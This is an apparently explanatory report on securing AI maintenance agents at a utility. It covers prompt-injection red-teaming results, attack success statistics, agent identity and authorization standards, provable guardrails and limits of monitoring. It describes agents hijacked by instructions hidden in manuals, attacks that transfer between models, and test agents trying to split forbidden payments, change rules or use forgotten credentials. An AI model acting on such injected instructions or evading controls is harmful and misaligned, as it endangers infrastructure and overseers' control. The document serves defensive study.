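Testers from CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so that the result would not just reflect tuning to the sample. The strongest existing attack had worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81%. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

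The 81% figure applies to one old model in a simulated office and does not show how vulnerable agents on sale today are. But a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have thought the agent fairly resistant, even though no one had yet tested it with an attack written for it.

CAISI also examined five harmful tasks separately and found that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and so did the possible damage. Making the agent run a malicious script was easy and dangerous, while making it steal and delete files was harder but would have had serious consequences. The utility should likewise report the attack success rate for needless inspections separately from the rate for pump shutdowns.

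### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, later invited the public to attack a much wider range of models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, and CAISI contributed to the analysis.

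The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The harmful action was always close to the agent's existing work. For example, an agent sorting emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user missed it. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model confirmed that the agent's final reply did not reveal the attack. The equivalent at the utility would be an agent that orders a needless shutdown and gives a convincing explanation for it.

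Participants hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored better on a science test were hijacked slightly less often, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. How a developer trained its models seemed to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help buyers choose a model.

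Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked against Opus 4.5. Participants also found a template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one agent and use it against another, so keeping outsiders from using the utility's own agent would give only limited protection.

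The researchers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also switched off the filters that some companies place around their models. But the bound holds only for attackers about as skilled as the participants, and it excludes attacks over several exchanges. Anthropic proposed the competition and its model came first, which is another reason for caution, but the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

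### What a success rate counts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who alters a popular manual may get many attempts from a single change, because the agent rereads the manual each time it plans work on that type of pump.

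Several published tests include results for both single and repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes Gray Swan's tests of that model with very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, and TechFeed reports how Claude Opus 5 handled 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
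|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five harmful tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, set of 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one of ten kinds of work order and never on the other nine. Its average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But if each kind were attacked 100 times, the attack would almost always succeed at least once on the vulnerable kind and never on the others, so the overall rate would be about 10%. The formula can also predict too low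 a rate, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

An attack that has worked once is much more likely to work again than an average attempt is to succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 is therefore a better measure of how many attempts it takes to find a working attack, about 200, than of how dangerous that attack is once found.

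The reported success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, but in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of the submitted attempts succeeded. A vendor could truthfully advertise whichever of these numbers looked best, so the utility should ask what the vendor counted as an attempt and in how many scenarios at least one attempt succeeded.

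### Fixed attacks and adaptive testers

A fixed test gives every agent the same prepared attacks, while an adaptive tester changes the attack after seeing how the agent responds. Both appear in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first open-weight model.

For the fixed test, the company planted one standard message in the data read by agents running on 11 open-weight models. The message was a request, written as if it came from the user, to do the attacker's task first. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 43% in one set of tasks and from 0% to 45% in another. The same message succeeded against one model, Muse Glimmer, 3% of the time in the first set and 17% in the second.

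Two of the results show how a low attack success rate can mislead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% on both sets, including 949 attacked episodes in the first. This is good evidence that it resists this message, but no evidence that it would resist a different one. The attack succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra only 1.2% of the time in the first set and 4.6% in the second. But even without an attack, the model completed just 61% and 22% of its ordinary tasks, and Reflection AI attributes its low attack rates partly to this inactivity. Because an agent that never issues a work order can't be hijacked, testers have to report how much useful work an agent completes as well as how often it resists attacks.

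Reflection AI then added a short policy to the agents' instructions, telling them to treat what tools return as data and not to take new instructions from it. The highest rate in the first set fell from 43% to 1.1%. The rate for the company's own model, Beam, fell from 3.1% to 0.3%, with little loss of useful work. This defence is worthwhile and easy to add, but it is awkward for the utility, whose agent reads manuals to learn what maintenance to do.

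For the adaptive test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker allowed up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts against Beam rarely worked, but across hijacking and three other kinds of attack, repeated attempts could succeed at least once in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained its hijacking attacker against Claude models, so one trained against Beam might do better.

Similarly, an earlier paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), showed that adaptive attacks could defeat published defences. Dziemian and colleagues note that some of these defences had reported a 0% attack success rate. Designers test a defence against the attacks they know about, so their results may not hold against a real attacker who looks for others.

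The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill. A low hijacking rate may mean that the agent is resistant or that the tester was unskilled, and two laboratories with different testers cannot easily compare agents. The utility could use a fixed set of attacks to check for deterioration after every update, and pay for an adaptive test before first use and after major changes.

### Results for newer models

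Recent models resist hijacking much better, though developers' figures come from different tests. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks in August 2026 but only about 0.05% of direct ones. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol failed against 2.87% of indirect attacks in October. Attacks hidden in outside material therefore remain harder to stop, and the utility's agent reads such material all day.

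Anthropic reports separate results for each setting, with and without safeguards. Attacks on its browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the browser agent in 129 scenarios. This result is impressive, but it applies to Anthropic's own software. The utility may not have the same protection if it connects the same model to its own code and work-order system.

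The environment an agent runs in can greatly affect how easily it is hijacked. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Outside testers also keep finding successful attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that simulates long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security and so has an interest in finding problems, but that does not make a working attack less of a problem. Gray Swan has repeated its competition through 2026 and, according to Reflection AI, is running a three-week public contest against agent software as companies deploy it. This should address the main gap in the original competition,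 which left out the companies' filters.

### From findings to common terms and requirements

CAISI's testers knew which model they were attacking, participants in the competition saw the whole conversation, and Reflection AI used a fixed message that required no knowledge of the target. The three success rates therefore measure different things, which a reader can easily miss when all three appear as "attack success rate".

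NIST's draft catalogue of attacks, SP 2400-102, provides terms for describing the differences. Hamin and four co-authors classify attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but they set no pass mark. A tester using these categories could record that the attacker wanted a needless pump shutdown, could alter one supplier's manual, and knew the agent's tools but not its prompt. Another laboratory could then repeat the test or explain how its own differed.

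OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first entry is agent goal hijack, and others include tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and memory poisoning. The utility could use the list to find gaps in its risk profile. The entry on memory, for example, might prompt someone to ask whether the agent stores the false service interval and keeps using it after the supplier corrects the manual. The list is easier to use than a taxonomy, but it cannot show how likely these risks are at a particular utility.

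ETSI's EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, comes closest to something an inspector could use. Its 13 principles cover the stages from design to disposal, and many of its provisions use "shall". Developers must design systems to withstand hostile and unexpected inputs, and must test the systems before release. Deployers must also test a system, and may give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

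An inspector can check whether a utility did these things, but the standard does not set how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. A baseline for every kind of AI system could hardly set those numbers, because a shopping assistant and a pump station need different ones. It could still require organisations to state what the attacker knew, how many attempts were made per scenario and whether the tester could adapt. Without these details, one afternoon of testing with outdated attacks could pass for a security test.

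### What a passed test supports

The utility could write its own requirement. For example, testers who know the agent's prompt and tools could choose 20 harmful outcomes, such as shutting down a station's only pump, and get 200 attempts to cause each one. They could alter manuals but not the utility's own records. The agent would pass if no harmful order reached a crew and it still handled an agreed share of ordinary maintenance correctly during the attacks.

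A pass would show that these testers, with this knowledge and 4,000 attempts, could not cause these outcomes in this version of the system. It would not set an upper limit on the risk the way thousands of ordinary maintenance trials can, because attacks are not a random sample. The next attacker may have an idea that none of the testers had, and more attempts by the same testers would not necessarily find it.

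The utility should also record how often the model wrote a harmful order that another safeguard stopped. If the model wrote 300 harmful orders and the work-order system rejected every one, the agent would pass, but the utility would know that the agent's safety depended on the rejection rules.

### Why defenders also limit permissions

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Training makes a successful attack less likely, and permissions limit what an attacker can do if one succeeds. For example, if the agent's account cannot write to the pump controls, a malicious instruction in a manual cannot make the agent change a setting directly.

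Permissions are less useful when the agent can do harm through actions its job requires, as in the competition and with false work orders. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. At the utility, one model could read the manual and return only a few fixed fields, such as the part number and the service interval in days. A second model, which never sees the manual, would plan the work from those fields.

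This design would stop many attacks, such as a hidden instruction to shut down a pump, because no field could contain the instruction. It would not stop the false sentence about seals, because "14" is a valid number of days. To catch that, the utility still needs its engineer to approve changes to service intervals.

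## Establishing who acted and with what authority

An engineer's approval is a weak safeguard if the agent, or someone using its account, can enter an approval in her name. The work-order system therefore needs reliable evidence about who did what. Suppose work order 4,117 sends a crew to replace a worn bearing on pump 14. The utility needs to answer four questions about it:

- Which agent issued the order?
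- For whom was the agent acting?
- What was it permitted to do at that moment?
- Did this particular order follow the rules?

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which checks an identity, from authorization, which decides what that identity may do. A successful login establishes only the identity, so the utility might know exactly which agent issued an order but not who had allowed it to. An agent with a valid permission to create work orders can also use it for an order that shuts down both pumps at a station.

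### Why a shared account answers none of them

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The quickest way to connect an agent is to reuse an existing service account. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented company that does this with a purchasing agent. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. The company has chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these clearly shows what happened on its own.

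Suppose the utility's agent shares an account with a scheduling script and two contractors' programs. The log shows that the account created order 4,117, but not which of the four programs did it or on whose behalf. The account's permissions don't show what the agent was authorised to do, because they combine what all four programs need and nobody chose them for the agent. The log also doesn't show whether any program checked the order against the utility's rules.

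Lending the agent a person's login can be worse, because the agent's actions are then logged under that person's name. Fisher reports that people commonly give agents their passwords, or run them on their own computers under their own accounts. If a planner did this, order 4,117 would appear to come from the planner, who could truthfully deny writing it. The planner could then also plausibly deny orders they had written themselves.

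### One work order, step by step

The utility can answer the four questions by combining existing standards. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes an example that runs from identity to revocation. The version below adapts it to the utility's agent.

The agent first needs an identity of its own. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines how to give identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When the agent's program starts, SPIRE checks facts the program cannot easily fake, such as which machine it runs on and which software image the machine loaded. If these match the utility's records, SPIRE issues a certificate that links the agent's name to a cryptographic key. The agent signs messages with the private half of the key, and other systems check the signatures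 with the public half. Certificates expire quickly and SPIRE renews them, so nobody has to store a permanent password.

SPIRE identifies the program but not everything that shapes its behaviour. If the vendor hosts the language model and replaces it with a newer one, the utility's own program is unchanged and receives the same identity. The utility therefore has to record the model version too, and relies on the vendor to report it correctly.

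Next, a person has to delegate some authority to the agent. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that allows one program limited access to another without the user sharing a password, as when someone lets a travel app read their calendar. At the utility, the head of maintenance tells an authorization server that the agent may create inspection and repair orders for pumps in the north district until 31 December. Basic OAuth describes permissions with short labels, and a label such as "create work orders" would cover every district. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add the district, the type of order and a cost limit.

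To issue order 4,117, the agent presents its certificate to the authorization server and receives an access token, a signed piece of data that lists the agent, the head of maintenance, the permitted actions, the system that should accept the token and an expiry time ten minutes away. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, and Fisher warns that people often leave tokens and permanent keys in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime limits the damage if a token is stolen. A protection called Demonstrating Proof of Possession also ties the token to the agent's private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The program code around the model should hold the token and the private key, because a hijacked model could reveal anything in its input.

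The agent then calls the tool that creates work orders. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent finds out which tools exist, what information each one needs and how to call it. MCP relies on OAuth for authorization, but neither standard checks whether pump 14 has a working standby. The work-order system therefore sends the request to a policy engine, a separate program that applies the utility's own rules. The engine checks that the pump is in the asset register and the north district, that a recent sensor reading supports the repair, and that the standby is running. It returns "allow" or "refuse", and the work-order system must enforce that answer whatever reason the agent gives.

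Finally, the work-order system writes a record, whether it accepted or refused the order:

| Question | Entry for work order 4,117 | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Maintenance agent 3.2, with its certificate and model version | SPIRE; the vendor for the model version |
| For whom? | Head of maintenance, under a standing delegation that ends on 31 December | Authorization server |
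| With what permission? | Create inspection and repair orders, north district. Token valid from 09:12 to 09:22 | Authorization server |
| Within the rules? | Allowed at 09:14 under version 18 of the rules | Policy engine |
| On what basis? | Vibration reading from pump 14 at 08:55, and the page and version of the manual | Sensor system and document store |

The agent should not write this record itself, because a faulty or hijacked agent could write a false one. To make later changes detectable, the system stores with each record a hash, a short code that it calculates from the record and the previous hash:

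hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits record 4,117, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash makes the next one wrong, and so on to the end of the log. An administrator with full control could recalculate all of them, so the utility should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. This makes the log tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, since the utility can detect a change but not prevent one. The hashes also can't reveal an order the system never recorded, or show that the sensor reading was right.

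### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet published a tested design for such a system. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026). The paper lists five areas to explore: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people who delegate authority, logging their actions, and tracking the origin of their prompts and data. It proposes using SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP, along with standards for managing accounts across systems and for writing detailed access rules.

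Much of the paper consists of questions, some of them hard. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another is what to do when an agent combines data that are harmless separately. At the utility, a planner may see pump locations and a crew may see maintenance dates, but combining them could show which stations will have no standby next Tuesday, which would be useful to a saboteur. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents can log their intent as well as their actions. Intent is harder to log because a program can record an action directly but has only the model's own account of its intent.

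The NCCoE would limit the project to agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. Its three suggested uses are office work, cybersecurity and software development, so a maintenance agent would need some adaptation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments", although the centre has released a summary of the responses.

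The responses also informed the August article, in which Fisher and Galluzzo criticise five practices: sharing credentials, using permanent keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too much on human approval. They argue that most of these problems are decades old and that existing standards address many of them. They also describe a newer risk in MCP's "elicitation" feature, which lets a person be asked for more information partway through a task. An agent could use it to obtain a password and then impersonate that person. MCP's documentation warns against requesting sensitive information this way. In the October article, Booth and three colleagues discuss design tenets for identity management systems.

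Companies broadly agree that agents should have unique credentials, narrow permissions and access that can be revoked at machine speed. Technology Policy Institute (2026) found support for these measures from Okta, Cloudflare and others when it reviewed comments on NIST's separate January request. Several of these companies sell identity products. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official, Doug Cossa, said in August that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities.

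### Where delegation breaks down

Sub-agents often cause problems with permissions and attribution. Suppose the maintenance agent asks a sub-agent to check whether a bearing is in stock. If the maintenance agent passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also create work orders, and the log will attribute them to the maintenance agent. The maintenance agent should instead exchange its token for one that allows only stock checks and names both agents. A sub-agent should never have more permissions than the agent that delegated to it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, includes this narrowing of permissions in the delegation framework it has proposed to NIST.

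Users can also exceed their own permissions by going through an agent that has more. A contractor who is not allowed to order shutdowns could ask the agent for one, and the agent's own token would allow it. When acting on a request, the agent should do only what both it and the requester are permitted to do. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that this gets complicated when an agent acts for several people within one task. If the agent combines two planners' requests into a single visit, the system should check each job against the permissions of the planner who requested it.

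Excess permissions are harder to notice because nothing fails when an agent has too many. Fisher notes that agents try several routes to a goal and may use tools nobody expected, or find forgotten credentials that give them more access. The utility could start with narrow permissions and widen them when the agent is refused something it legitimately needs. This delays some repairs, so an engineer has to be available to issue the order by hand. Some software companies, including SpruceID, favour policy languages that a program can analyse mathematically. With such a language, the utility could check that no combination of its rules lets the agent write to the pump controls, which is more reliable than reading the rules.

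A revoked permission can keep working if systems accept a token until it expires. A hijacked agent that creates one order per second could create 600 in ten minutes, or three weeks' normal work. The work-order system could check every order with the authorization server, which allows immediate revocation but stops all orders if the server fails. The utility should accept that risk because it handles only 200 orders a week and its engineers can write them by hand. It also has to revoke any tokens the agent obtained for its sub-agents, and telephone the crews, because revoking a token does not cancel orders the crews already have.

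This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. If a supplier's agent asks the utility's agent for pump data, the utility can verify the supplier's signature but not how carefully the supplier controls its agents. The NCCoE leaves untrusted outside agents to possible later work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observes that current bot-detection systems mainly try to block automation, so they aren't designed to recognise an agent that a customer has authorised. It reports calls for standards that bind an agent to the person who gave it authority. The identity systems that agents rely on have specifications, but the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that these systems are still maturing in use.

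The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed delegation and traceability for agents at its recent San Francisco meeting. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. A log that links every order to a planner helps investigators, but it also lets managers track how the planner works. The utility could store planners' names separately and release them only for an investigation.

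### Making the agent show that an action is safe

Even with sound delegation, somebody has to decide whether each order is acceptable. A proposal presented at an ITU workshop addresses what its proponents call a "crisis of review", in which agents produce work faster than people can check it and can't be trusted to check one another. The person responsible either becomes a bottleneck or approves everything. According to ITU's summary, the proposed solution is to state the constraints before the agent acts and require evidence that each action meets them.

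This takes a model of the system in which the agent acts, a definition of safe behaviour in terms of that model, and evidence that the agent's action meets the definition. In civil engineering, the equivalents are models of physics, load limits, and design files and reports. At the utility, the model could be a table of every station's pumps and their current state. The definition of safe might be that each station always has at least one running pump. The evidence for order 4,117 would be a calculation showing that the standby keeps running while the crew works on pump 14.

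The proposal compares agents to regulated contractors, who receive an explicit specification and have to show that they met it. ITU cites software that already automates compliance checks against tax codes, building codes and financial regulations. These are favourable cases because their rules were written down in detail beforehand. An instruction such as "Do not order unnecessary maintenance" is much harder to formalise, and a utility that checked only the instructions it could formalise might neglect the others.

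### What a provable guardrail covers

The most ambitious version of this idea would prove that an agent can never take the system into a forbidden state. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the model is the attacker, is highly capable and knows all the rules. The agent has to submit each action in a fixed format, which a separate program translates into logic. They don't ask the model to supply a proof, because the proof might describe a different action from the one it carries out.

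A solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of conditions true together, then examines this formula:

C = s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ

Here *s* is the current state, ⟦*j*⟧ is the translated action, Φ is the set of safety rules and ∧ means "and". The system allows the action if the conditions can all be true together and blocks it if they contradict one another. For example, if the standby at pump 14's station is off, an order to switch off pump 14 contradicts the rule that one pump must run.

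The proof uses induction. The system starts in a safe state. If the solver blocks the next action, the state stays the same, so it is still safe. If the solver allows the action, the new state satisfies the rules. Every state the agent can reach is therefore safe, no matter how many steps it takes or how cleverly it plans them.

The guarantee holds only if the translation matches what the action really does, with no side effects outside the model. The agent must also be unable to change the rules or the recorded state, or to act without going through the check. Wu and colleagues state these conditions and describe converting open-ended language into formal actions as an unsolved research problem. In a work order, for example, the solver can check a field that reads "switch off pump 14", but a free-text instruction for the technician to throttle another pump by hand would fall outside the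 model.

The formula tests whether an action is compatible with safety, so the recorded state also has to be complete. If the standby's status is missing, the solver can satisfy the formula by assuming that the standby is on. A stricter check would block any action that could lead to an unsafe state consistent with the data. The proof also covers only changes that the agent makes. If the standby breaks down an hour after the solver approves order 4,117, the station has no running pump even though every step of the proof was correct.

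Wu and colleagues tested the design with six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, agents tried to make forbidden payments by splitting them into smaller ones or changing the rules. In another, an agent tried over 12 rounds to move data out of a simulated company network. The system blocked all the attacks and no legitimate payments, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. These results show that the design can run quickly, but they are weak evidence about security elsewhere because the researchers wrote both the rules and the scenarios and present the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism.

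Such a check would still be worthwhile for the utility's few firm rules about physical equipment. It tracks earlier actions, so an agent could not evade a limit by splitting a large job into small ones. Engineers can also audit a dozen rules more easily than they can audit a language model.

### An authorised order can still be wrong

Suppose the crew opens pump 14 and finds nothing wrong with the bearing. The sensor had come loose and was itself vibrating. The repair order was a mistake, even though nobody had broken a rule. The agent's identity was genuine, the head of maintenance had delegated the authority, the token was valid, the policy engine had found a recent reading that supported the repair, and the standby kept running. A formal proof about the pumps would also have been correct.

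The record also only partly shows who is responsible. The head of maintenance authorised a class of orders for several months and never saw this one. Her signature shows that she accepted the arrangement, but presenting it as her approval of order 4,117 would be misleading. ITU notes that people remain accountable under current law for what agents do, but the log is not enough to determine whether she, the vendor or whoever fitted the sensor is to blame.

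The record is most useful for finding other mistakes of the same kind. The utility can search for every order that relied on the loose sensor and cancel the ones that crews have not started. NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among their incident response practices. But the entries for order 4,117 all looked normal, so nothing in them would have prompted a search. The utility learns of the mistake only if the crew reports that the old bearing was sound.

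## Checking agents after deployment

If an agent has a crew replace a bearing that was still in good condition, the crew may see no reason to report that it was. Checking an agent after deployment largely means getting facts like this to someone who can act on them.

Tests before release cannot supply those facts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that developers run most of these tests in controlled settings, while real use is more varied than any test. Their report, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, treats monitoring as a necessary addition to testing.

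Two researchers have used mathematical logic to argue that no finite set of rules can make monitoring unnecessary. If they are right, the utility will still have to spend money and attention on monitoring, however good its rules are.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, who works at NIST, extends this result to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unwanted inputs or actions.

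Vassilev's argument starts with a policy, Π, that classes some prompts as unacceptable. These prompts form the set Γ. A checker, *C*, receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* proves it. Vassilev first assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. Γ is then infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to an unacceptable prompt makes a longer unacceptable prompt.

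The rest follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Pick a number *n*. For a prompt *x* in Γ, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, *T* is true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker confirms *T* for some *x*. The program then outputs that *x* and stops.
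4. This program is short, because writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits and the rest of the code has a fixed length. If *n* is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would have output *x* with far fewer than *n* bits, which would make *T* false. The checker therefore never confirms *T* for any prompt, although *T* is true for infinitely many.

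Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The proof shows that a checker cannot establish a certain fact about how far a prompt can be compressed, but a guardrail doesn't need that fact.

Suppose the utility bans every prompt that contains the word "chlorine". A ten-line filter can enforce the ban perfectly, since it only has to find that word. The theorem still holds, because some of the banned prompts cannot be generated by any short program and the checker cannot prove this. The filter blocks those prompts anyway. Step 3 also assumes that a program can go through the prompts in Γ. To do that, the program would have to identify which prompts belong in Γ, and a program that could do so would already be a perfect guardrail.

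Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table with the right verdict for each one would be a perfect checker. The table would be too large to build, since 26 letters and a space give about 10¹⁴³ strings of just 100 characters, but Gödel's theorem has no bearing on its size. The proof also has a gap, because in one of its two cases *T* is false and so cannot be the unprovable truth claimed in the theorem.

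Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails. This advice is better than the proof, which NIST (2026) presented in June as support for it. The ambiguity of language, which Vassilev also discusses, supports the advice better. A historian and a thief could ask the same question about bank encryption, and a filter may have only the question to judge by. Past attacks also support the advice, including those in the competition where participants hijacked all 13 models.

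### Why no rulebook can certify every safe program

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, reaches a narrower conclusion by a sound proof. The November paper considers an agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rule, can read the code and can run it for as long as it likes. The result depends on three assumptions:

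- The programs use a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rule concerns only what a program visibly does.
- Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

A rulebook is *sound* if it never certifies a program wrongly. Pérez-Acle asks whether a sound rulebook could also be complete, for each of three rules:

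| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Response: answer every request eventually | No | No |

Violations of the safety rule are easy to certify. The gatekeeper runs the program until it performs the forbidden action, and the number of steps this takes is the certificate.

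Compliance is harder because any computation can be built into a program that runs it and then, if it finishes, performs the forbidden action. The program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, so a complete rulebook would contain a certificate for every computation that runs forever. The gatekeeper could then determine whether any computation finishes by running it and searching for a certificate at the same time, until either the computation finished or the search found a certificate. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every computation, so the complete rulebook cannot exist.

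One example uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test even numbers one by one and perform a forbidden action if it found an exception. The code is short and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

Making the rulebook longer doesn't remove the gap. For any sound rulebook whose checking program has *n* bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about *n* bits that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Any such certificate would be false, so a sound rulebook can't produce one, and the program never performs the action.

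If the rule covers only the first million steps, the gatekeeper can check the program by running it for a million steps. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program, because someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A real computer's finite memory also makes the question answerable in principle, but a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, too many to check one by one.

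### Guarantees for restricted systems

The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee: a complete verdict on every program in an unrestricted language. A gatekeeper can usually manage with less. If *P* is the set of permitted programs and *O* the set it is obliged to admit, it needs a checkable set *A* such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

Such a set contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing forbidden, but it may leave out other safe programs. Several existing systems make this trade-off. The verifier for eBPF, which lets people add small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. In proof-carrying code, the programmer must supply the proof. The Ethereum blockchain limits how much computation each transaction may use.

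The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with small artificial models, using the crudest possible list, which admits a model only if it contains no forbidden action. The list never admitted a forbidden model. It admitted 71.9% of the permitted models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Partial checks can also work well on programs that nobody designed to defeat them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Running them for 128 steps missed none at any length. Random instructions don't resemble the code an agent writes, so these rates would not apply to agents, but they show that a check can perform much better on typical programs than in the worst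 case.

The theorem does not apply to the utility's agent as long as the agent only fills in the fields of a work order. The number of possible orders is finite, and a program can check every field against the asset register and the shutdown rules. If the agent began writing its own scripts to analyse sensor data, the theorem would apply to them. The utility could then set a time limit and accept only scripts in a simple approved form.

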